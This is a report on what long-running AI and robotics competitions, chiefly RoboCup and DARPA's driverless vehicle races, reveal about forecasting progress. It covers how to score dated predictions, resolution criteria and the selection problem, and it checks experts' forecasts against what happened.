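# What Long-Running Grand Challenge Competitions Reveal About Forecasting AI Progress

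## The five competitions and the kinds of prediction they contain

A grand challenge is a public, hard and clearly stated task, meant to draw many teams and to show progress in a field. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics have set many of these, and some have run for decades. The long-running ones have produced results on roughly the same task over many rounds, which are scarce elsewhere in AI. Plotting the best result of each round against time gives a progress curve. This report covers five such competitions: RoboCup, DARPA's vehicle races, ImageNet, CASP and the computer Go tournaments. The question is whether anyone could have used their results at the time to foresee the breakthroughs or the stalls.

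RoboCup is a yearly tournament in which robots play soccer. According to RoboCup's history, Minoru Asada, Yasuo Kuniyoshi and Hiroaki Kitano decided in June 1993 to start a Japanese robot league, and widened it within about a month because researchers abroad wanted to join. The first official games followed in 1997, with over 40 teams. Entrants program robots to find the ball, move, pass and shoot on their own. In the three-a-side matches that UT Austin (2026) described, one robot keeps goal and two attack. Goals now decide the matches, but the first humanoid contest, in 2002, had other events as well. *Humanoid Robots in Soccer* (Gerndt, Seifert and colleagues, 2015) lists balancing on one leg, penalty kicks and a free demonstration before judges, with a 20% penalty for using a commercial robot. By 2026 the humanoid league had three size divisions, with 22 teams in the largest (Robohub,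 *#RoboCup2026*, 2026).

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held its first Grand Challenge on 13 March 2004. It offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles tried, and the best went about 7 miles. DARPA then doubled the prize, as it reported to Congress (DARPA, 2006), and picked 23 starters from 195 applicants for a 132-mile race in October 2005. Teams learned the exact route two hours before they set off, and some vehicles finished.

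Fei-Fei Li and other computer-vision researchers ran the ImageNet challenge, a test of image recognition, every year from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. The program then made five guesses at the category of each photograph in a new set, whose labels the organisers withheld. The score was the error rate, the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

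CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a biology contest in which entrants receive the sequence of a protein, a chain that folds into a particular shape, and must predict that shape. Laboratories have already measured the structure, or are about to, but nobody has published it, so entrants can't look up the answer. Independent assessors then compare the entrants' models with the measured structures. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, which has run every two years since 1994. In the 2024 round, according to CASP (2026), more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models for some 150 targets.

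Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, normally on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The foundation of Ing Chang-Ki, a Taiwanese patron of the game, sponsored a yearly computer tournament from 1985 to 2000. The winning program then played trainee professionals, mostly in their early teens, with a handicap that let the program place extra stones before the human's first move. The records Nick Wedd collected at computer-go.info list fourteen prizes, from 100,000 Taiwanese dollars for winning with 17 stones up to 40 million for winning an even match. Other organisers ran tournaments and exhibition games long after the foundation's sponsorship ended.

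| Competition | First held | Stated goal | Date in the goal | Measure | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCup | 1997 | Humanoid robots "shall win a soccer game" against "the winner of the most recent World Cup" | "By the middle of the 21st century" | Match results, under rules that change yearly | Running; first 11-a-side humanoid match in July 2026 |
| DARPA vehicle races | 2004 | "Accelerate autonomous ground vehicle technology development" | None for the prize; 2015 in the law behind it | Distance covered, then time | Ended after a third race in 2007 |
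| ImageNet challenge | 2010 | Estimate what photographs contain, for image search and automatic labelling (paraphrase) | None found | Share of test photographs with no correct guess in five | Ended in 2017 |
| CASP | 1994 | "to provide rigorous assessment of computational methods for modeling macromolecular structures" | None | Closeness to the measured structure | Running; 17th round closed to entries in September 2026 |
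| Computer Go (Ing prizes) | 1985 | Beat trainee professionals in an even match, four games of seven (paraphrase) | None in the prize list | Handicap at which the program wins | Ended in 2000 with ten of 14 prizes unclaimed; programs beat top professionals in 2016 and 2017 |

### Four kinds of statement about the future

The stated goal of a competition is the achievement that its organisers say it exists to bring about, with or without a date. If there is a date, it is often an aspiration or a deadline, though people tend to quote it as a forecast. An aspiration is an end that a group sets itself because it seems worth working towards, and a deadline is a date that an authority imposes. Someone can set either without believing that the date is likely to be met. Only named predictions and extrapolated trends are forecasts. A named prediction is a named person's claim about when something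 will happen, which others can later check. An extrapolated trend continues a progress curve at its past rate.

RoboCup's 2050 goal is an aspiration. In the founding paper, *RoboCup*, Kitano, Asada and colleagues gave no year. They wanted a team that could beat Brazil's World Cup side and thought this would take "decades of efforts, if not centuries", which is a very loose forecast. A later version of the passage, in RoboCup's *Objective*, keeps the decades, drops the centuries and sets the middle of the 21st century as the target, which makes it mostly a statement of intent. In *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026), the organisers trace the 2050 goal back to RoboCup's beginning in 1997.

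The people closest to the project do not treat 2050 as an estimate. In the World Economic Forum's *Robot football* (2022), Peter Stone, who has worked on robot soccer since the 1990s, said that whether AI will conquer the game is "a source of debate and uncertainty" among researchers. In AIhub's *A history of RoboCup with Manuela Veloso* (2026), Veloso, another founder, recalls an attempt in the early 2000s to change the goal to robots playing alongside people by 2050 instead of beating them. *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026* (Smith, 2026) calls the first full-size humanoid match another step towards the ambition, but both teams were robots.

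Gerndt and colleagues came closer to a forecast. In 2015 they estimated that a generation of robots takes three to five years to develop and mature, which left seven to twelve generations before 2050. On the same assumption, about five to eight remain now. To turn this count of attempts into a date, one would also need to know how much each generation improves on the last and how much improvement is still needed.

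The military target behind DARPA's races came from the defence authorisation act for 2001, in which Congress made it a goal of the armed forces that "by 2015, one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned". The goal shows what Congress wanted but is very weak evidence of what engineers expected. The armed forces missed it. DARPA's own prize, by contrast, set a performance to reach and left open how many attempts that might take.

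A deadline can help bring about its goal if it comes with funding. RoboCup's founders took the Apollo programme as their model, but President Kennedy could ask Congress to pay for a Moon landing, while RoboCup has depended largely on university teams that find their own funding. For that reason alone, RoboCup's target date deserves less weight than a funded one.

CASP's organisers state their goals without a target score or year, and ImageNet's appear to have done the same. Both competitions compared the entrants in each round, so anyone who wanted a forecast had to extrapolate from the scores of past rounds.

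### Scoring a dated prediction

Programs won Ing's prizes at 17 stones in 1991, at 15 and 13 stones in 1995, and at 11 stones in 1997, a steady gain of one stone a year. A forecaster who extended that trend in 1997 would have expected a program to win an even match in about 2008. But programs lost all nine of their prize games at nine stones between 1998 and 2000, and no professional lost an even match on the full-size board until October 2015, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

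The simplest score is the error in years, the predicted date minus the actual one. Here it is 2008 − 2015 = −7, or seven years too early. (A professional is a somewhat harder opponent than Ing's teenagers, so this is a little unkind to the line.)

This measure has two limits. Until the event happens, only a minimum error can be computed, and it grows each year after the predicted date. The date of the event also depends on when somebody holds the test. In December 2010 the amateur player John Tromp beat the program Many Faces of Go four games to none to settle a bet. According to computer-go.info, a different program, Zen, beat Tromp three games to one in a rerun in January 2012. Someone who had predicted a machine victory in 2010 would have lost a yes-or-no bet but been only about a year off. Zen might have won some months earlier if anyone had arranged the match.

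A single date also hides how sure the forecaster was. Suppose that two people in 1997 both gave 2008 as their best guess for an even-match win over a professional. By the error in years they tie. Now ask each for the probability that it will have happened by the end of 2005, of 2010 and of 2015. One is confident and answers 5%, 95% and 99%. The other is unsure and answers 40%, 55% and 70%. The true answers were no, no and yes, which count as 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, is the average of the squared gaps between the probabilities and the truth, and lower is better:

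- confident: (0.05² + 0.95² + 0.01²) / 3 ≈ 0.30
- unsure: (0.40² + 0.55² + 0.30²) / 3 ≈ 0.18

The unsure forecaster does better, and should, because they allowed for a long delay. Giving a probability for every year makes the same comparison possible in finer steps. It also lets a forecaster assign some probability to the event never happening, which is impossible with a single predicted date.

### What has to be settled before anyone can score

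All this assumes that people agree the event took place. Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide this, and small differences in their wording can change the answer. In DARPA's 2005 race, the truck TerraMax covered all 132 miles at an average of 10.2 miles per hour, which took about 13 hours against a limit of ten. The answer to "how many vehicles will complete the course?" is therefore five, but it becomes four if the question adds "within the time limit".

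Many forecasts about AI also refer to human performance, so they need a human baseline, which is a measured human score on the same task. That baseline can vary a great deal depending on which humans play and how well they know the machine. In 1995 the program HandTalk, with a 13-stone handicap, beat two of three strong young players who had met it only once before. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur roughly ten ranks weaker than those players, gave it at least 17 stones and won. A rank is worth about one stone, so based on rank alone, Gailly should have been able to give it only about three. He had played many games against the program to learn its weaknesses, and Wedd thinks this mattered more than the possibility that the copy on sale was weaker than the tournament version.

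A test is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. CASP came close to saturation for single proteins in 2020, when many predicted structures were about as accurate as laboratory ones. The organisers have since shifted their focus to problems where current methods fail, such as predicting how antibodies bind to their targets, and for 2026 they dropped single proteins from one of their categories. Forecasters need to know whether a curve has flattened because the test is saturated or because the methods have stopped improving, since both look the same on a chart.

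### The selection problem

All of these five competitions except RoboCup are famous largely because of a breakthrough in the competition or in related work: the vehicles that finished the desert course, the sudden fall in ImageNet errors in 2012, the protein structures predicted in 2020, and AlphaGo. Someone who learned about grand challenges from this list would conclude that slow progress usually ends in a sudden advance.

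Many other contests ended without a breakthrough. The Loebner Prize, first held in 1991, offered a gold medal and $100,000 for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a conversation that included sound and pictures. It ran until 2019, and nobody won the gold. The Winograd Schema Challenge tested common sense by asking what a pronoun in a sentence referred to. Its organisers ran it only once, in 2016, when the best entry got 58% right on questions where guessing gets about half. Ing's higher prizes also lapsed. Adding just the Loebner and Winograd contests to the original five lowers the share with a breakthrough from four in five to four in seven, and nobody knows how many forgotten contests should also be counted. A fair estimate of how often contests end in a breakthrough would need a list of challenges drawn up when they began.

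Even the failed competitions are hard to interpret. Programs learned to play Go and to answer Winograd's questions after the prizes had ended. Sponsors give up when they run out of money or patience, which is only weak evidence of how hard the task is.

The choice of 2050 has the same weakness. RoboCup defends its fifty-year goal by claiming that fifty years passed between the Wright brothers' first aircraft and the Moon landing, and also between the first digital computers and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The first gap was actually 66 years, from 1903 to 1969. More importantly, both examples are successes chosen in hindsight. Fusion power, which physicists had already pursued for more than forty years by 1997, would have suggested a longer wait.

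## A goal set half a century ahead in RoboCup

RoboCup's mid-century goal is for fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat "the winner of the most recent World Cup" under FIFA rules. A goal this distant helps forecasters only if interim results show how far the robots still have to go. RoboCup has almost thirty years of results, but for most of that time they show very little about this.

### From penalty kicks to eleven a side

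The robots at the first humanoid contest, in 2002, ranged from 20 cm to 180 cm tall, and many needed a cable or a remote control. In the walking event, each robot walked five times its own height, rounded a pole and walked back. Scientific American's *Human-Free Kick* (2002) describes makers staying close with outstretched hands, although catching a robot brought a 30-second penalty. The goalkeepers in the penalty kicks reacted so slowly that they could only try to get in front of the ball.

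By 2004 every robot played without human control. Robots under 60 cm began playing two-a-side games in 2005, and teams grew to three robots in 2008 and four in 2014. The largest robots did not start regular games until 2017. For years a fall could wreck them, and some weighed over 40 kg, enough to hurt somebody.

At the end of the 2013 tournament, RoboCup's trustees told all the leagues that progress had been only incremental and that teams were not really aiming at the 2050 goal. The humanoid league responded by raising the height limit of its smallest class from 60 cm to 90 cm, more than doubling the area of the pitch, and adding a fourth player to each team. But Gerndt and colleagues reported that matches in 2015 still consisted of two ten-minute halves because the batteries were small and the motors weak for their weight.

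Nine years later the biggest robots were still unsteady. Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The human in the loop* that human-sized robots needed a person walking behind them to catch them when they fell. According to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Engineers Become 6-Time RoboCup Soccer World Champions* (2024), one of the champion team's two robots fell that summer in a game that did not count and broke both arms. The robot then won 3–0 without its arms, which suggests the opposition was weak.

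In 2025 the largest robots played three a side, and teams no longer assigned a handler to each one, as the trustee Alessandra Rossi explained in AIhub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026). On 5 July 2026 humanoid teams played eleven a side for the first time, and B-Human from Bremen beat HTWK Robots from Leipzig 4–0.

RoboCup called the robots in that match full-sized. However, DFKI (2026), the German research centre that runs B-Human with the University of Bremen, reports that the team played in the Middle division of the main tournament with a commercial humanoid, the Booster K1. RoboCup's *Humanoid Soccer League* (2026) requires robots in that division to be under 125 cm tall. If B-Human used the same robots in the eleven-a-side match, its players were no taller than an average eight-year-old.

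### Why the scores give no trend line

Plotting a progress curve requires roughly the same task in every round, but RoboCup's organisers keep making the task harder. They enlarged the pitches, removed the coloured goals and corner poles that helped robots find their position, and changed the ball and the permitted robot heights. In 2015 they replaced the carpet with artificial turf 30 mm deep, on which robots struggle to walk and the ball doesn't roll as far. A team could therefore improve a great deal from one year to the next without scoring more goals.

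If rule changes had a regular effect on scoring, a forecaster could correct for them. Gerndt and colleagues expected average goals per game to climb as teams improved and to drop after each new rule, but they found only a weak relation. The middle size class's average fell when it moved to a larger pitch in 2011, while the smallest class's average rose slightly after the same change in 2014.

A more basic problem is that goals measure the gap between two teams. In 2025 Tsinghua University won the adult-size final 5–3 after earlier wins of up to 16–0 (CGTN, 2025), and the Leipzig team won the final of the smallest class 11–0 (HTWK Leipzig, *Robot soccer*, 2025). Tsinghua won the 2026 final 6–2 (Tsinghua University, 2026). If every team had doubled its skill between the two tournaments, these scores might have been the same.

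The RoboCup Humanoid League's draft *Roadmap from 2022 to 2050* (2022) lists measurements to take during matches, including a robot's highest speed over five seconds, the distance of its kicks and how long it plays without human help. If collected the same way every year, these measurements would track the robots' progress regardless of opponent. The organisers planned to introduce them gradually, since people would have to annotate video from several cameras.

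### The roadmap checked against events

The *Humanoid League Proposed Roadmap* (2014) is the nearest thing to a set of forecasts. In it, the technical committee of RoboCup's Humanoid League planned changes every five years until 2040.

| Date | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Artificial turf, white goals, 10 m pitch, four a side | Turf, white goals and four a side arrived; the pitch stayed at 9 m |
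| 2020 | One size class, robots of at least 60 cm, 20 m pitch, six a side, 20-minute halves, running | No in-person event in 2020 or 2021; in 2022 two size classes, a 14 m pitch for the largest robots, no running |
| 2025 | Robots of at least 80 cm, 30 m pitch, six a side, 25-minute halves, jumping and heading | Largest robots played three a side on a 14 m pitch |
| 2030 | Robots of at least 100 cm, 50 m pitch, eight a side, competitive games against amateurs | Not yet due; people beat the winning humanoid team in a 2025 match |
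| 2035 | Robots of at least 120 cm, 70 m pitch, games against junior champions | Not yet due |
| 2040 | Robots of at least 140 cm, full pitch, 11 a side, 45-minute halves, every game against people | Not yet due; two robot teams played 11 a side in 2026 |

The committee was mostly right about 2015, which was one year away when it made its plans, but wrong about nearly everything for 2020 and 2025. The pandemic explains only a little of the delay, since the organisers had already decided by 2019 to abandon fixed dates. They said research advances through breakthroughs rather than in a straight line. They had also planned to abolish the class for the smallest robots in 2020, but in 2019 it drew more applications than the other two classes combined.

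The 2022 draft replaces dates with conditions. The pitch grows once at least three teams have robots that can cover its current length in 20 seconds and kick the ball half that distance. On a 14 m pitch, that means a speed of 14 / 20 = 0.7 metres per second. The last pitch before full size is 65 m long, so the required speed there is 65 / 20 = 3.25 metres per second, or about 12 km/h. This is a sensible way to run a league, but it gives forecasters no dates. The speed requirement is also low, since 12 km/h is a jogging pace for a professional player.

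Progress on pitch size is slow. RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *Newsletter #2* allowed for a pitch of up to 22 m in the Large division in 2026, but in January the organisers thought they were unlikely to use one that large.

Eleven-a-side play, on the other hand, came fourteen years before the roadmap's date. The supply of robots partly explains this. According to the 2022 draft, building eleven robots would cost a team too much. Both teams in the 2026 match used robots from one manufacturer, Booster Robotics of Beijing, and it is far easier to assemble 22 players when many teams own similar machines. The match is therefore weaker evidence of skill than its early date suggests.

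### Matches against people

Games against human opponents avoid some of these difficulties, because people change much less from year to year than robots do. The middle-size league uses wheeled robots up to 80 cm tall. *RoboCup MSL* (Soetens, van de Molengraft and Cunha, 2014) reports that the league's champions have regularly played a team of RoboCup's trustees since 2007. The pitch grew to 18 by 12 metres in 2007 and was still that size in 2014.

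RoboCup's trustees beat the robots 4–1 in 2019, with Peter Stone scoring all four goals, according to theScore's *Robots are coming for all of our sports* (2019). They won 4–2 in 2024, according to IO+'s *Eindhoven Tech United soccer robots are world champions*. The margin shrank from three goals to two in five years, and at that rate it would reach zero in 2034. After the 2024 match, Fernando Ribeiro, a trustee, similarly said the robots would be "quite close" in ten years.

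The line deserves almost no weight. In a game with five or six goals, luck can easily shift the margin by two, so a change of one goal is no evidence of progress. The human team isn't quite constant either. Stone said in 2019 that the match got a little harder each year, and joked that the trustees couldn't tell whether the robots were getting better or they themselves were getting older.

Matches against better players have not made it much clearer how robots compare with people. In 2022 Tech United, the wheeled team from Eindhoven, played five professionals from the women's team of the Portuguese club Vitória SC. The women scored three early goals, then gave the robots more room to show what they could do. The match ended 4–4, and the robots won the penalty shoot-out 4–3. Penalties suit the robots, because by 2014 one in their league could already shoot more accurately than people.

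Speeds in the wheeled league show clearer progress until 2012. Robots typically moved at less than 1 metre per second before 2002 and exceeded 4 by 2011. Teams were by then winning through fast solo runs, so in 2012 the organisers banned robots from dribbling over the halfway line. Passing improved, as intended, but the rule also sharply reduced average speed, so speeds from before and after the change cannot be compared to measure progress.

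Soetens and colleagues also expected the league to have moved from wheels to legs by around 2025, but it had not. In July 2025 the trustees announced that the wheeled leagues would leave the international competition after 2027 so that everyone could concentrate on humanoids, and RoboCup (2025) invited the wheeled teams to help shape the new league. The change should help with the 2050 goal, but it will end the longest run of matches against people, and the humanoid series has barely begun. People beat the champion humanoid team in 2025, though Rossi, who played in the match, found the robots "surprisingly fast".

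### Why progress stalled and then sped up

For twenty years the main obstacle was the robot's body. University teams mostly used small electric motors with stiff gears. These gave too little power for their weight, and landing from a running step could have damaged the gears. Most teams also planned each step to keep the robot balanced over its feet. This works for walking on flat ground, but teams had not got their robots to run or jump with it. Company laboratories had stronger machines, but universities could seldom afford to develop anything like them, and many struggled to pay for travel.

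Robots built by the Korean company Robotis let new teams join quickly, but the robots could not run. Robotis released a small soccer-playing humanoid in 2011, and by 2014 half of the teams applying to the smallest class used it or a design based on it. That year the University of Pennsylvania won the adult class with a modified robot that Robotis had built for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest.

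The commercial robots of 2025 were much stronger. HTWK Robots received theirs from Booster in April (HTWK Leipzig, 2025). The team transferred the software it had written for an older robot, used AI to teach the new one to run, dodge and stand up, and had become world champion by 20 July. In learned walking, a program typically practises in simulation and receives a reward for moving without falling, so nobody has to work out each step by hand.

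In 2026, 38 of the 59 humanoid teams used Booster's robots, and teams using them won all three divisions, according to The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they're coming for the human World Cup* (2026). The number of teams with the largest robots rose from four to 22 in one year. Much of the money for the new robots came from outside RoboCup. A later section discusses spending as a cause of faster progress.

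*Scientific American* came close to predicting this in 2002, when it suggested that advances in robot teamwork could pass quickly to humanoids once the hardware was good enough. The Leipzig team's three months fit that suggestion well, though its software came from another two-legged robot. But the article didn't say when the hardware would be ready. Rossi and colleagues correctly expected robots' physical performance to "break through rapidly", but they based this largely on artificial muscles, and the robots that won in 2025 and 2026 had electric motors.

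Other experts were far too cautious. In 2019 Jacky Baltes, a robotics researcher who helped write the league's roadmaps, told theScore that it might take 40 years for a humanoid to beat a child in a race of any length, and perhaps another five or ten to beat the world champion. By 2026 humanoids had beaten a human record for the half-marathon, according to The Next Web. On the error-in-years score, his forecast was at least 33 years too late (2059 − 2026), although Baltes offered the 40-year figure only as a possibility.

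Published comparisons of running speed are just as outdated. In 2024 Rossi and colleagues named Honda's ASIMO, at 9 km/h, as the fastest running humanoid with electric motors, compared with 44.72 km/h for the sprinter Usain Bolt. The men's half-marathon record is about 57 minutes, so a robot that beats it must average more than 22 km/h.

That is well over twice ASIMO's top speed, held for 21 km. Fast professional soccer players reach about 35 km/h, but only in short bursts, and they also stop, turn and collide with each other. Robots on the soccer pitch are much slower than those on the road. In June 2025 Booster's founder, Cheng Hao, gave the soccer robots' top speed as 1 metre per second, or 3.6 km/h, and compared their play to that of five- or six-year-olds (The Asia Business Daily, *China Hosts First Humanoid Robot Soccer Tournament*). Because his company supplies the robots, he has an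 incentive to rate them generously.

### What would count as winning

The one-sentence goal is too vague to serve as resolution criteria. FIFA's rules don't limit a player's size or shape, because no such limit has been needed. Rossi and colleagues point out that a team could build a robot that exactly fills its goal, or a striker that fires the ball from a cannon. Such a team might win within the rules without impressing anyone. Chess and Go raised fewer problems of this kind, because the computer only had to choose moves.

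In 2010, Stone and fellow roboticists Michael Quinlan and Todd Hester proposed a stricter standard. Each robot would have two arms, two legs and at most two cameras, both facing forward. No robot could be larger, run faster or kick harder than the human maximum, and the team's combined size, speed and kicking could not exceed those of the best professional side. Robots would communicate only by sounds that people can hear. In 2026, RoboCup robots still exchanged wireless messages, and the RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026) prescribes the format.

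With these limits, the forecast is about whether robots can match the best players in judgement and teamwork, because engineers can't win through sheer power. This goal is closer to what the founders wanted and probably harder to reach. The philosophers Francisco Javier Lopez Frias and Jose Luis Perez Trivino would reject even a victory under these limits, because they argue that playing a sport requires a certain attitude as well as skill. Their objection matters for what people will say about a robot victory, but it can't help decide whether a forecast was right, because no match result could confirm or refute it.

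Several smaller points could also decide the answer:

- 2050 is itself a World Cup year, so the "most recent" champion depends on the month of the match.
- The goal is to win "a soccer game", and one game leaves room for luck. A robot team with a 10% chance in each match would win at least one of five with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.
- Nothing in the goal settles whether a penalty shoot-out counts, or whether the human side must play at full strength. The match against Vitória SC raised both questions.

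The champions would also have to agree to play. Heavy robots that sprint and tackle could injure them, and a club is unlikely to risk a valuable player for an exhibition match.

### Is 2050 on course?

The case that robots will meet the goal in time rests on the last two years. Humanoids used to need a person to catch them when they fell, and now they play without one. A commercial market now pays for better robot bodies, whether or not RoboCup does. The Leipzig team showed that software can be moved quickly to new machines. There are 24 years left, the same amount of time as between the wobbling robots of 2002 and the match in Incheon, and progress is much faster now than it was for most of that period.

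No robot team is known to have beaten even a team of academics in open play. At the 2026 tournament, UT Austin's robots tried to pass free kicks to teammates that were not on the field, and its strikers took so long to line up shots that defenders had time to block them. Better software might soon fix both faults, but faster legs will not. Robots are only now starting to run, which the 2014 committee wanted them to do by 2020, and they have yet to show headers, hard tackles or 90 minutes of play against athletes.

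The recent evidence should count for more than the slow years, because the weak robot bodies that caused the stall are being replaced. It is therefore a serious possibility that robots will be able to outplay the best human team by 2050. An official match under rules that both sides accept is less likely, because it would also require the champions' consent.

Nearer-term tests would narrow the range of forecasts. The league plans to merge its divisions into two, one for robots that can play with children up to age ten and one for robots that could play against teenagers and adults. If the organisers held a match every year against the same age group, on the same pitch and with the same number of players, forecasters would have a usable series of results within a few years.

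## A prize for finishing the course in DARPA's vehicle races

DARPA required a vehicle to finish a course within a time limit, a much nearer target than RoboCup's. Such a threshold leaves little doubt about who has succeeded, but it is less useful to a forecaster. A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the losers came, and a single pass is weak evidence that a machine is ready for everyday use.

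Congress had asked for less than DARPA's races demanded. The law that set the 2015 goal, as quoted in DARPA's *Congressional Mandate*, refers to "unmanned, remotely controlled technology". A combat vehicle that a soldier steered remotely would therefore have counted towards the one-third, whereas the vehicles in DARPA's races had to drive themselves. Journalists tended to miss this difference. For example, FCW's *A race to the technological frontier* (February 2007) described the law as an order to make a third of all military ground vehicles autonomous, and called this "seemingly impossible".

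### Three races in under four years

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles of mock city streets |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Teams that qualified | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5, four of them in time | 6 |
| Best result | 7.4 miles | 6 hours 53 minutes, or 19.1 mph | Just over 4 hours |
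| First prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million, to Stanford | $2 million, to Carnegie Mellon |

The 2004 race was over by 11:30 a.m. According to Route Fifty's *Online Extra*, two of the 15 teams withdrew at the last minute, and several of the rest barely left the start. Carnegie Mellon's Hummer, the favourite, knocked off its front fender and lost the sensors there, drifted off the route and got stuck on a rock. The Golem group's pickup truck stalled on a hill after 5.2 miles because the team had limited its accelerator to half.

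In 2005 Stanford's car, Stanley, overtook one of Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles near the 100-mile mark and won by about 11 minutes. The last stretch was a mountain pass with a sheer drop on one side. Driving 66 cm further left "would have been fatal in many places", according to a paper on the car quoted in *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21* (Buntz, 2025).

DARPA held its third race, the Urban Challenge, at a disused air base in California. Vehicles had to merge into moving traffic, cross busy junctions, overtake, make U-turns and get around a blocked road. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that about 150 officials judged the vehicles against the state's driver handbook. Stanford's car crossed the line 19 minutes after Carnegie Mellon's.

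DARPA had also made this city much simpler than a real one. It gave every team a digital map of the roads, and the course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Professional drivers supplied the human traffic. Even so, the cars from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed, and both were still among the six finishers.

### What the finishing line hid

The distances the vehicles covered show a less abrupt improvement than the prize results, which went from no winner in March 2004 to a winner 19 months later. In 2005 the median vehicle covered 26 miles, about three and a half times the best distance of the year before, and 21 of the 23 went at least 8 miles. If the mountain pass had stopped all five finishers, the prize would have gone unclaimed again, even though the field had improved greatly.

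The reports from 2004 also allow a comparison of the same teams in both years:

| Team | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon (Red Team) | 7.4 miles | 132 miles |
| Golem Group | 5.2 miles | 22 miles |
| TerraMax | 1.2 miles | 132 miles |
| Caltech | About 1 mile | 8 miles |
| ENSCO | A few hundred yards | 81 miles |
| CajunBot | About 20 yards | 17 miles |
| Axion | A few feet | 66 miles |
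| Virginia Tech | None; brakes locked at the start | 44 miles |

Every team went further, but their order changed a lot. A single run depends heavily on luck, since one bad setting can end it. The 2004 distances were therefore a bad guide to which teams would do well next, though they reflected fairly well how poor the whole field was. Nobody could have used them to predict the next winner, because Stanford only formed its team in July 2004. Distance is also an uneven scale, because the steep slopes and switchbacks in 2004 began after about five miles, roughly where the best vehicles stopped.

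The causes of failure were more informative. Locked brakes, a limited accelerator and a computer that had to restart are ordinary faults that a team can fix in months. But one of DARPA's programme managers had found in earlier tests that vehicles treated tall weeds and shallow puddles as solid barriers, a harder problem to fix. Someone who weighed both in 2004 could reasonably have predicted much longer runs the following year, but the evidence didn't justify predicting five finishers.

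Better evidence was available by the summer of 2005. In May, DARPA staff visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle make three runs over a 200-metre course with turns and obstacles. In the week before the race, 43 teams tried to qualify on a 2.5-mile course with a narrow gate, a steep hill and a tunnel that blocked satellite positioning. The first vehicle to attempt the course completed it, 23 teams finished at least once, and five completed all three runs. DARPA found that the teams that did well in qualifying also did well in the desert, and that scores from the May visits and even from application videos correlated with the race results.

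DARPA said race results had a high correlation with results from the qualifying week, but gave no figure. The tests ranked the teams well and showed some months ahead that the field was far stronger than in 2004. They could not establish whether any team would finish, because a 2.5-mile run will seldom expose a fault that occurs once every 50 miles.

Distance has its own weakness as a score, because it can't exceed the length of the course. All five vehicles that finished in 2005 scored the same 132 miles, though some might have gone much further.

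### The military target in 2015

Before the 2007 race, a DARPA spokesperson told Scientific American that the agency was satisfied the military was on the right track. The goal was for one-third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, but that year the US armed forces had none in regular service. They had bought thousands of small remote-controlled robots, mostly for bomb disposal, but those were not combat vehicles.

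The Army was counting on Future Combat Systems, a very large programme to develop a new family of crewed and robotic vehicles. The Defense Department cancelled it in 2009, and the Army dropped the remaining robotic vehicles in 2011. The military examples in DARPA's (2014) ten-year retrospective on the races were still in development, including a driverless version of the TerraMax truck for the Marine Corps. The Army later began another programme, the Robotic Combat Vehicle, and built prototypes, but cancelled it in 2025.

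Remote-controlled vehicles would have satisfied the law, and engineers could already build them in 2001, so the failure to meet its target is poor evidence of how hard autonomous driving is. The failure had more to do with budgets, changing wars and whether commanders wanted the vehicles. Unmanned aircraft did become routine, and Buntz notes that Russia and Ukraine have each flown thousands of drones a day. Congress was right to expect machines to take over dangerous military work, but it set its target for the wrong type of machine.

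### Predictions for driverless cars

William Whittaker, who led Carnegie Mellon's team, told Electronic Design after its 2007 victory that once people's idea of what is possible changes, "it never goes back". Self-driving cars then attracted money and talent. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, went on to start Google's self-driving project, which later became the taxi company Waymo. Participants and companies soon began to predict when self-driving cars would arrive.

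| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Burns, head of research at General Motors, which sponsored the 2007 winner; January 2008 | Driverless cars on the road by about 2018 | General Motors still had only test cars in 2018 |
| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google; September 2012 | Ordinary people able to use them within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020 |
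| Chris Urmson, technical head of the 2007 winning team, then at Google; March 2015 | Aimed to ensure that his son would not need a driving licence four and a half years later | No driverless service was open to the public in late 2019 |
| Ford; August 2016 | Driverless vehicles in volume for ride-hailing in 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| Waymo; March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 57,000 trips a day in February 2026 |
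| Elon Musk, head of Tesla; April 2019 | Over a million Tesla taxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small pilot in June 2025 |

All six predictions were too early. The table is not a fair sample, since journalists repeat bold predictions more often than cautious ones, and the people who made these had cars to sell or investors to impress. Some of the errors also depend on wording. Volunteers in Phoenix were riding in Waymo's cars by 2017, with an employee behind the wheel, so Brin's prediction was right if those rides count and three years early otherwise.

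Urmson gave a much better forecast in 2016, and it has roughly come true. He told an audience in Texas that the wait for self-driving cars might be three years or thirty, and that it would be a bit of both, because the cars would arrive in easy places long before hard ones.

In February 2023, more than 15 years after the Urban Challenge, Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles with nobody at the wheel. The total reached 96 million miles by June 2025, 220 million by March 2026 and 271.3 million by June 2026. In late October, Alphabet's chief executive said it was more than 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

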